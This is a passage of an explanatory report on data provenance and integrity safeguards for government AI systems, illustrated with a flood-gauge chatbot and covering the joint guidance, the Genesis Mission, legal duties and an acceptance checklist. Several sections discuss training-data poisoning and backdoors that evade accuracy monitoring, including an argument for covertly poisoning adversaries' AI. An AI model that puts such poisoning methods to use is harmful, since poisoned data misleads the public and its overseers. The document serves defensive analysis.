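More citations do not necessarily mean better answers. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found no significant link between how often six models cited sources and how accurate they were, though six models is a small sample. Agnoli and colleagues also found that accuracy was unrelated to how well the cited pages supported a summary. A statement can match its source and still be wrong because the source is wrong, as with the 2.40-metre peak.

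The river chatbot can do better than a general assistant because most of its answers depend on a few numbers. Ordinary software can copy the peak from the file into the answer, so the model cannot alter it. The citation should link to the permanent address of the version used and open at the line showing the gauge, the date and any correction. If it linked to the latest version instead, the resident would see 4.20 metres there and 2.40 in her saved answer, and she could not tell whether the chatbot had misread the file or the agency had changed it.

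## Applying the safeguards in government AI systems

When the university downloads a file from the water agency, two organisations hold a record of it. If the agency runs the chatbot itself, it publishes, hosts and uses the data, and one administrator may control the archive, the signing key and the log of answers. A change by that administrator could pass every check, because the agency would be comparing its data with its own records.

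A government's answers can also affect people's rights and safety. Suppose a council refuses a resident's claim for flood damage because the chatbot gave gauge 417's peak as 2.40 metres, below the 3.50 metres at which water reaches her street. If she appeals a year later, the council will have to show which data it relied on. Other government systems can do more harm. *How to Apply the 'Tyrant Test' to Technology* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the US Department of Homeland Security's latest inventory lists more than 200 uses of AI, deployed or in development. At least 23 involve facial recognition or other biometric identification, where a mislabelled photograph could send officers to the wrong person.

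### The joint guidance on AI data security

In 2025, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain issued joint guidance that covers most of the safeguards a government system needs. It is meant for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including military contractors, owners of national security systems, civilian federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

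The guidance is not binding. It describes its steps as recommended and sets no penalty even where it uses the word "must". A government could make the steps compulsory through a contract or an internal rule, but it would have to reword them first, because a supplier told to verify data "as much as possible" can always argue that it did.

| Recommended step | What the water agency would do | What the step leaves open |
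|---|---|---|
| A signed, append-only record of data changes | Log each correction, and send the log's newest hash to an outside transparency log | An agency that holds both the record and the key can rewrite both |
| Hashes in storage and transit | Compare every file with the manifest each night | Whether the original reading was right |
| A signature from whoever revises the data | Give each hydrologist a personal key | Whether the revision was justified |
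| Certification by suppliers | Ask the chatbot's supplier for a signed statement about its data | What the supplier has to check first |
| Stopping training when a check fails | Halt the flood model's training run and audit the archive | What to do with a chatbot that is already answering questions |

The first step is meant to ensure that no single party can change data undetected. This requires someone outside the agency to hold part of the evidence, but the guidance does not specify that. The guidance also allows for the possibility that an organisation may need to delete old material that is no longer relevant. A company can reasonably do this with its private training data, but a public archive should at least keep the hash of each deleted file and the reason for deleting it.

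If the certificate of the database that holds the training data fails a check at the start of a training run, the team should abort the run and audit the whole database for modifications. The team should also check the manifest, because a certificate can fail simply because somebody forgot to renew it, and it can pass even though an employee with valid access has altered a file. The existing flood model can keep producing forecasts during the investigation, because it was not trained on the data covered by the failed check.

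The guidance also recommends adding clean training data to outnumber the poisoned examples. Later experiments by Souly and colleagues weaken that advice, because the number of poisoned documents an attack needed hardly depended on the amount of clean text. Extra data may still help against ordinary errors, but an agency should not rely on it to dilute an attack.

### Sudden changes and gradual ones

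Data drift occurs when the data reaching a model gradually comes to differ from its training data. For example, when a river bed silts up, the same flow produces a higher water level. The joint guidance suggests using the speed of the change to tell drift from an attack, since slow changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to be attempts to compromise the model.

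The guidance's first example of drift, a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, undermines this rule. Every value in such a feed rises by 61% when the units change. The river archive has many similar cases.

| Change at gauge 417 | Speed | Cause | What identifies the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| All levels become 3.28 times higher | Overnight | A script stopped converting feet to metres | The script version and the raw file |
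| The level rises three metres | A few hours | A flood | Rainfall and upstream gauges |
| New readings fall by a millimetre a day | Months | An ageing sensor | A hydrologist's reading from a measuring staff |
| Old peaks fall by a millimetre in each release | Months | An intruder | An earlier manifest |

Even if attacks do tend to be abrupt, most abrupt changes will be innocent, because attacks are rare. Suppose one change in 500 is an attack, 80% of attacks are abrupt, and 40% of innocent changes are abrupt too. Out of 10,000 changes:

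```
                 attacks     innocent     share that are attacks
abrupt              16         3,992              0.40%
gradual              4         5,988              0.07%
```

In this invented example, an abrupt change is six times as likely to be an attack as a gradual one, but more than 99% of abrupt changes are still harmless. An agency under constant attack would get different figures. The example shows why staff should not infer the cause of a change from its speed. They can reasonably check abrupt changes first, since those can do the most damage in a day.

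Some attacks, including backdoors and the medical misinformation that Alber and colleagues tested, can leave a model's scores on standard tests unchanged, so monitoring accuracy would miss them. The agency learns more by comparing manifests, which reveal an edit to an old file equally clearly whether it changes a value by one millimetre or three metres.

### What a supplier can certify

The agency may buy a language model for its chatbot from a company that trained it on billions of web pages. The joint guidance advises buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that the supplier's data and models are free from "known compromised data". Because the certificate covers only known compromised data, a supplier that has never looked for bad data can easily sign it.

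A truthful certificate can also become useless. In early 2025, a supplier could have honestly certified a stroke-risk model trained on the Kaggle table that Gibson and colleagues later discredited, but the model would still have been unfit for use.

The guidance sets a higher standard for curators, the people who compile datasets. They should be able to certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contains no malicious or inaccurate material when they publish it. Nobody can establish this for a large dataset. If a curator reads 3,000 randomly chosen files out of a million and finds no bad ones, the usual statistical rule (three divided by the sample size) gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of the files are bad. The dataset could still contain almost 1,000 bad files, and the estimate assumes the curator would recognise every bad file in the sample.

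A certificate is more useful if it records work that somebody else can repeat:

```
dataset:        river levels, release 950
Merkle root:    5f20b8...
files checked:  949,910 of 949,910 against the signed manifest
files read:     3,000, chosen at random; none found wrong
withdrawals:    agency's notices up to 28 February 2027
not checked:    sensor calibration before day 401
duty to warn:   within 2 working days of learning of a fault
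signed by:      the supplier's head of data
```

The last three lines matter most to the buyer. They list what nobody has examined, require the supplier to report faults that emerge later, and make one person accountable. For example, if the agency withdraws gauge 233's files, the supplier has two days to say whether its model used them. The certificate does not need to promise that the data is clean.

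A contractor that avoids checking its data can also face legal risk. Under the US False Claims Act, it can be liable for a false statement to the government if it acted in deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of the truth. But a vague promise is hard to prove false, which is another reason for agencies to ask for specific checks.

### Provenance in the Genesis Mission

The largest current test of these ideas in government is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched on 24 November 2025 to train scientific AI models on federal research data. The White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) calls this data the world's largest collection of scientific datasets. The order put the Department of Energy in charge and gave it until 24 March 2026 to identify the first datasets and models, a task that was to include metadata and "provenance tracking". By the same date, the department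 also had to plan how to bring in data from other agencies, universities and companies, with cybersecurity measures in proportion to the risk.

The department must set "uniform and stringent" rules for outside partners' access to data and vet each user. Other federal agencies that contribute data are only encouraged to follow good security practice, so a university researcher may have to pass more checks to read a dataset than the agency did to supply it.

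The Genesis Mission executive order does not define provenance tracking or require hashes or signatures for datasets. Its annual reports to the President must cover topics such as the platform's status, users and scientific results, but need not mention data errors or security incidents. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025), in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, add that an executive order cannot provide new money or legal authority, and that this one directs only the Department of Energy to take specific actions.

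The official copy of the order has better protection than the order requires for scientific data. The Government Publishing Office signed the file digitally, so readers can check that nobody has altered it since the office released it. The signature dates from 9 April 2026, over four months after the President signed the order, so readers have only the office's assurance that the text did not change in the earlier period.

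By its first anniversary, the Genesis Mission had 297 research projects at 369 institutions, 20 participating federal agencies and a new supercomputer, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). These figures measure activity, but the share of datasets that a user can trace to an instrument would be more useful for judging the safeguards.

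The plans for the data are more informative. Grisham (2026), in *AI as a National Instrument for Science, Energy, and Security*, presented them in May as co-leader of the mission's data team. Each laboratory or scientific field keeps control of its own data and remains responsible for curating it, while a "data contract" sets the conditions for joining the shared platform. The documentation has three levels:

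- structured metadata, which lets software find and index a dataset
- a data card, which explains its background, file structure and methods
- a datasheet, written by people, which covers its limitations and what its creators know from experience

Only published, "elite" datasets would get a datasheet. This rations experts' time sensibly, but a model does not distinguish elite datasets from the rest. With only the first two levels, the river archive might not record anywhere that gauge 417 reads low when the weir gates are shut.

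Leaving data with the people who understand it is also sensible, though the quality of the records will vary. The data contracts are the obvious place to set a minimum quality standard. A contract could require a signed manifest for each release, a contact who answers questions, and notice of every correction within a day. Grisham's slides list data security standards, a cybersecurity framework and rules for access by AI agents among the major remaining challenges.

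The proposal to store the AI's own reasoning and responses beside the platform's data, as context for later models, needs particular care. Suppose an AI agent estimates a missing river level as 2.40 metres and the platform saves the estimate next to the measurements. A second model could learn the estimate as an observation, and a third could cite the second model's output as confirmation. The platform should label each stored output with the model that produced it and the files that model used, and exclude it from any count of independent sources.

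Argonne National Laboratory is also asking outside organisations to contribute models with openly available parameters to the mission, and says these models "should have transparent provenance". The request would be far more useful if it specified a minimum standard, such as a signed bill of materials that names the training datasets.

Some of the infrastructure now exists. Fermilab, the US particle physics laboratory, is supplying petabytes of storage for the American Science Cloud, which connects the Genesis Mission's data, models and computers (Fermilab, 2026). GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* reports that the cloud has launched, but the Department of Energy's *American Science Cloud* page still describes science teams using early prototypes and says what the platform will do "once deployed".

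The Genesis Mission also includes river data. In the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), the Interior Department commits to combining its data on water, minerals, underground energy and living things. Every row of the combined data should record its source file and version.

Funding may determine how much of this documentation gets written. Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, told FedScoop in late November that preparing existing datasets for AI still requires "a huge amount of effort". *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that both chambers of Congress had rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow up to about $468 million for Genesis work, but Congress had not passed a budget.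 When money is short, managers tend to cut documentation before computing because people notice missing documentation only when something goes wrong.

### Which duties bind an agency

An agency deciding what it has to do, as opposed to what it would be wise to do, needs to separate law from advice.

| Rule | Who has to follow it | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| US budget office memorandum M-25-21 (2025) | Federal agencies, for AI that strongly affects rights or safety | Tests before use, and an assessment that covers the quality of the data |
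| US budget office memorandum M-25-22 (2025) | Federal agencies that buy AI | Contract terms on data ownership and on the supplier's use of government data |
| NIST's general security controls (SP 800-53) | Federal agencies | Tools that detect unauthorised changes, except in low-risk systems |
| NIST's planned control overlays for AI | Nobody, unless an agency adopts them | A selection of those controls adapted to AI |
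| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Providers of high-risk systems | Records of where training data came from, and data as free of errors as possible |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Measures against data poisoning |
| UK code of practice on AI cyber security (2025) | Nobody | The source and date of training data taken from the public web, and hashes for released models |
| UK guidelines on making government data ready for AI | Nobody | Well-documented, machine-readable datasets |

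The first US memorandum applies when an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. The river chatbot probably would not be covered when a resident asks about last year's flood out of curiosity, but would be if the council used its answers to decide compensation claims. Agencies had a year to comply, until April 2026. They must stop using a covered system that does not comply unless a senior official grants a waiver. In December 2025 the budget office also told agencies that buy language models to obtain documents such as model or data cards.

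NIST's general controls come closest to a binding duty to check hashes. They also include a provenance control, but agencies have to choose to add it because NIST left it out of all three standard sets, for low-, moderate- and high-risk systems. The AI overlays that NIST proposed in August 2025 are a natural place to include it for all agencies, though an overlay is only guidance until someone adopts it.

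Contract terms can fill gaps if they are clear. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the US government, has revised its standard clause for AI contracts. According to a summary in Lawfare's *Latest in Cybersecurity & Tech*, the clause still doesn't establish what the government's data protections cover. For the river agency, a useful clause would state whether the chatbot's index and its log of answers count as government data. If they belong to the contractor, the agency may lose its evidence when the contract ends.

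The EU has the strongest duties on paper, but they cover a limited set of systems. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in water supply and systems that decide who gets public benefits. A chatbot that answers questions about past floods is probably not on the list. Article 10 also mainly covers data used to train and test models, so it adds few safeguards for the documents a chatbot searches. Organisations that use a high-risk system must separately ensure that any input data they control is relevant and representative, which partly fills this gap.

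The timetable has also been uncertain. As passed in 2024, the Act applied both articles to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this, to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses. An agency should therefore confirm the date in the current text of the Act before planning around it. Fines may not deter public bodies much, since each member state decides how far they apply to its own authorities.

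The British code is voluntary, but it gives the most practical advice on public data of these documents. Developers who take training data from the web should record at least the address and time of each download, so that when somebody reports a poisoned page, they can check whether they have it. The European standards body ETSI has based a technical standard on the code, so a buyer in any country can make the advice binding on a supplier by citing the standard in a contract.

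### Public data as a military target

Most of these rules were designed to guard against criminals, careless staff and poor suppliers. Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue in *The Data Is the Target* that militaries now have a reason to corrupt data too. As militaries come to depend on AI that analyses large amounts of data, corrupting that data becomes a way to weaken them, and civilians who use the same data may also suffer.

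Militaries increasingly depend on AI. The US military uses the Maven Smart System for tasks that include targeting decisions in the Iran conflict, and Russia, China and Israel are adopting comparable systems. Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target US bases. These examples show a motive for corrupting data, but none shows that anyone has done so. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* lists data poisoning among the failures researchers have observed in experiments, and warns that such failures could lead a system to mistake civilian sites for military ones.

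The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), published by a centre at the West Point military academy, argues that the United States should covertly poison the training data of adversaries' AI. But much training data is public. If an intelligence service planted false river levels in an open archive to mislead a foreign army, a US flood agency's model trained on that archive would learn them too, and secrecy would prevent the service from telling the agency why its forecasts were wrong.

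INSS, an Israeli national security research institute, explains that people misled by poisoned data may not notice. Propaganda works only on people who see it, but poisoned data reaches people through a search result or an AI system's answer, and they may never see the original falsehood.

International law offers limited protection. The Lieber Institute's *Poisoned Wells Before The War* describes a growing mismatch between such methods and the structure of the law. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilian objects, but experts disagree about whether data is an object. An operation in peacetime, months before any fighting, may fall outside that law altogether.

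A river archive has some military value. Army engineers need past levels to judge where vehicles can cross, and a hostile state might want a city's flood barriers to stay open during a flood. Without any secret technology, the agency can prepare by keeping copies of the archive and its manifests in another country, as Estonia does with important government databases in Luxembourg. It can also have staff read a sample of gauges by eye each month, because a state that controls the sensors' software can falsify readings before anyone signs them. Since an attacker may prepare years ahead, the agency should keep its oldest manifests as carefully as its newest.

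### An acceptance checklist for the river-gauge assistant

Before the chatbot opens to the public, the agency should require evidence for each item in the table below. The table covers the case where a contractor built and operates the chatbot.

| Item | Evidence required | Who signs | What failure triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's key | Its hash matches the copy in the official gazette | The agency's security officer | No data enters the index |
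| Release | A valid signature, a newer number than the last release, and every file accounted for | The contractor's head of operations | The chatbot keeps the last good release and shows its date |
| Provenance | A raw file, sensor number and script version for each file | The hydrologist responsible for the gauge | The files go into quarantine |
| Plausibility | Results of range, neighbour and rainfall checks, with a reason for each decision | A second hydrologist | The chatbot marks the value "under review" |
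| Outside models and data | A certificate that lists checks, omissions and a duty to warn | A named officer of the supplier | The agency rejects the component |
| Figures in answers | 500 test questions, each answered with the exact figure and a link to the right version | A tester who works for neither party | The contractor fixes the fault and repeats the whole test |
| Corrections | A trial correction reaches the chatbot within an hour | The agency's data manager | The launch waits |
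| Current levels | The chatbot gives the time of each reading and notices when the feed stops | The duty flood forecaster | The chatbot stops giving current levels and refers people to the flood line |
| Old answers | An investigator reconstructs 20 past answers without the contractor's help | The agency's records officer | The launch waits |
| Outside copy | The university computes the same Merkle root for the same release | The university's data librarian | The agency publishes the mismatch and opens an inquiry |

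The agency should settle the last column before launch, when nobody is under pressure. Switching the chatbot off is not always the safest response to a failure. During a flood, thousands of people may ask whether to leave their homes, and a missing answer can be as dangerous as a wrong one. So when a release check fails, the chatbot keeps using the previous release for questions about the past, and when a live feed fails, it sends people to staff who can see the river.

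The signatures help only if the people who sign can refuse. A tester whose fee depends on a successful launch has a reason to be lenient, and a hydrologist who has to approve 1,000 files by nine o'clock will not have time to read them all. Each signature should cover a file that contains the evidence, so that investigators can later see what the signer was given.

A perfect score on the 500 questions would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.6%. At 10,000 questions a day, that could still mean up to 60 wrong answers. The result holds only if the test questions resemble real ones, so the tester should draw them from the agency's telephone and email enquiries, including the badly worded ones.

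The agency should also break things deliberately and see whether the right alarm goes off. Before launch, a small team could:

- change gauge 417's peak from 4.20 to 2.40 in the chatbot's index
- put release 949 back on the server after release 950
- remove ninety days of files from one gauge
- sign a release with a key that the agency has revoked
- feed a false but plausible level into a sensor before the agency signs the file

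The first four should trigger the hash, version, completeness and key checks. The fifth will pass all of those, and the plausibility checks may miss it too. If nobody finds it within a month, the agency will know roughly how long a faulty sensor could mislead the public.

Acceptance should lapse whenever the contractor changes the model, the search software or the signing key. The answer logs should outlast any deadline for a complaint or a court case. The EU Act's six-month minimum for logs from high-risk systems would be too short for a resident who appeals after a year.

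### Checking an agency that alters its own data

Only two of the checklist's ten signatures come from people independent of both the agency and its suppliers. One is the tester, who checks only the chatbot's answers. The other is the university's librarian, who checks the archive, but the agency could ignore any mismatch the librarian finds. Freilich and Kesselheim found 99 federal datasets that agencies had substantially edited without notice, and the agencies' own procedures had not prevented it. The usual security controls are designed to detect unauthorised changes, so they would not flag a change ordered by the head of an agency.

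US law has the same gap. The Information Quality Act requires agencies to have guidelines for the quality and integrity of the information they publish, and lets affected people ask for corrections. But the Office of Management and Budget's guidelines under the act define integrity as protection from unauthorised access or revision, and courts have generally refused to let people sue under the act. If an agency lowered a recorded flood peak, a resident could ask it to restore the earlier figure, but the agency itself would decide whether the change had been wrong.

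Several official bodies can investigate further. An inspector general works inside an agency and can demand its records, but the President can dismiss inspectors general, as President Trump did with about 17 of them in January 2025. The Government Accountability Office is more independent because it works for Congress, but it cannot monitor every dataset. Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation can remove the label that marks official figures as meeting its standards, but its parent body also oversees the national statistics office, so the two are not fully separate. Judges can order an agency to restore data, as one did with the CDC's vulnerability index, but someone first has to notice the loss and show that it harmed them.

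Libraries and universities, by contrast, can detect a change overnight by comparing manifests, but they cannot make the agency explain it or hand over the raw files. They should therefore work with the auditor. If a university finds that an old peak reading is now lower and the log has no entry for the change, it could send both signed versions to the auditor, who has the power to demand the sensor's original output and question the person who made the edit.

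The agency can also make itself unable to change files without a public record. It could announce that a release is valid only if the university has countersigned it, and have the forecasting team's software reject any other. Before signing, the university's program would confirm that release 951 consists of exactly release 950, the new day's files and the changes listed in the public log. The university would not judge whether a correction was right. New readings should be exempt, so that a fault at the university cannot delay a flood warning. Only changes to older files, which can wait a day, would need the countersignature.

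A determined agency could still write a false reason in the log, end the arrangement or stop measuring the river. The first two would leave a public trace, but falsified readings might not. An auditor needs evidence that the agency does not control to find those, such as a neighbouring country's gauges, satellite images, insurance claims or flood marks on residents' walls.
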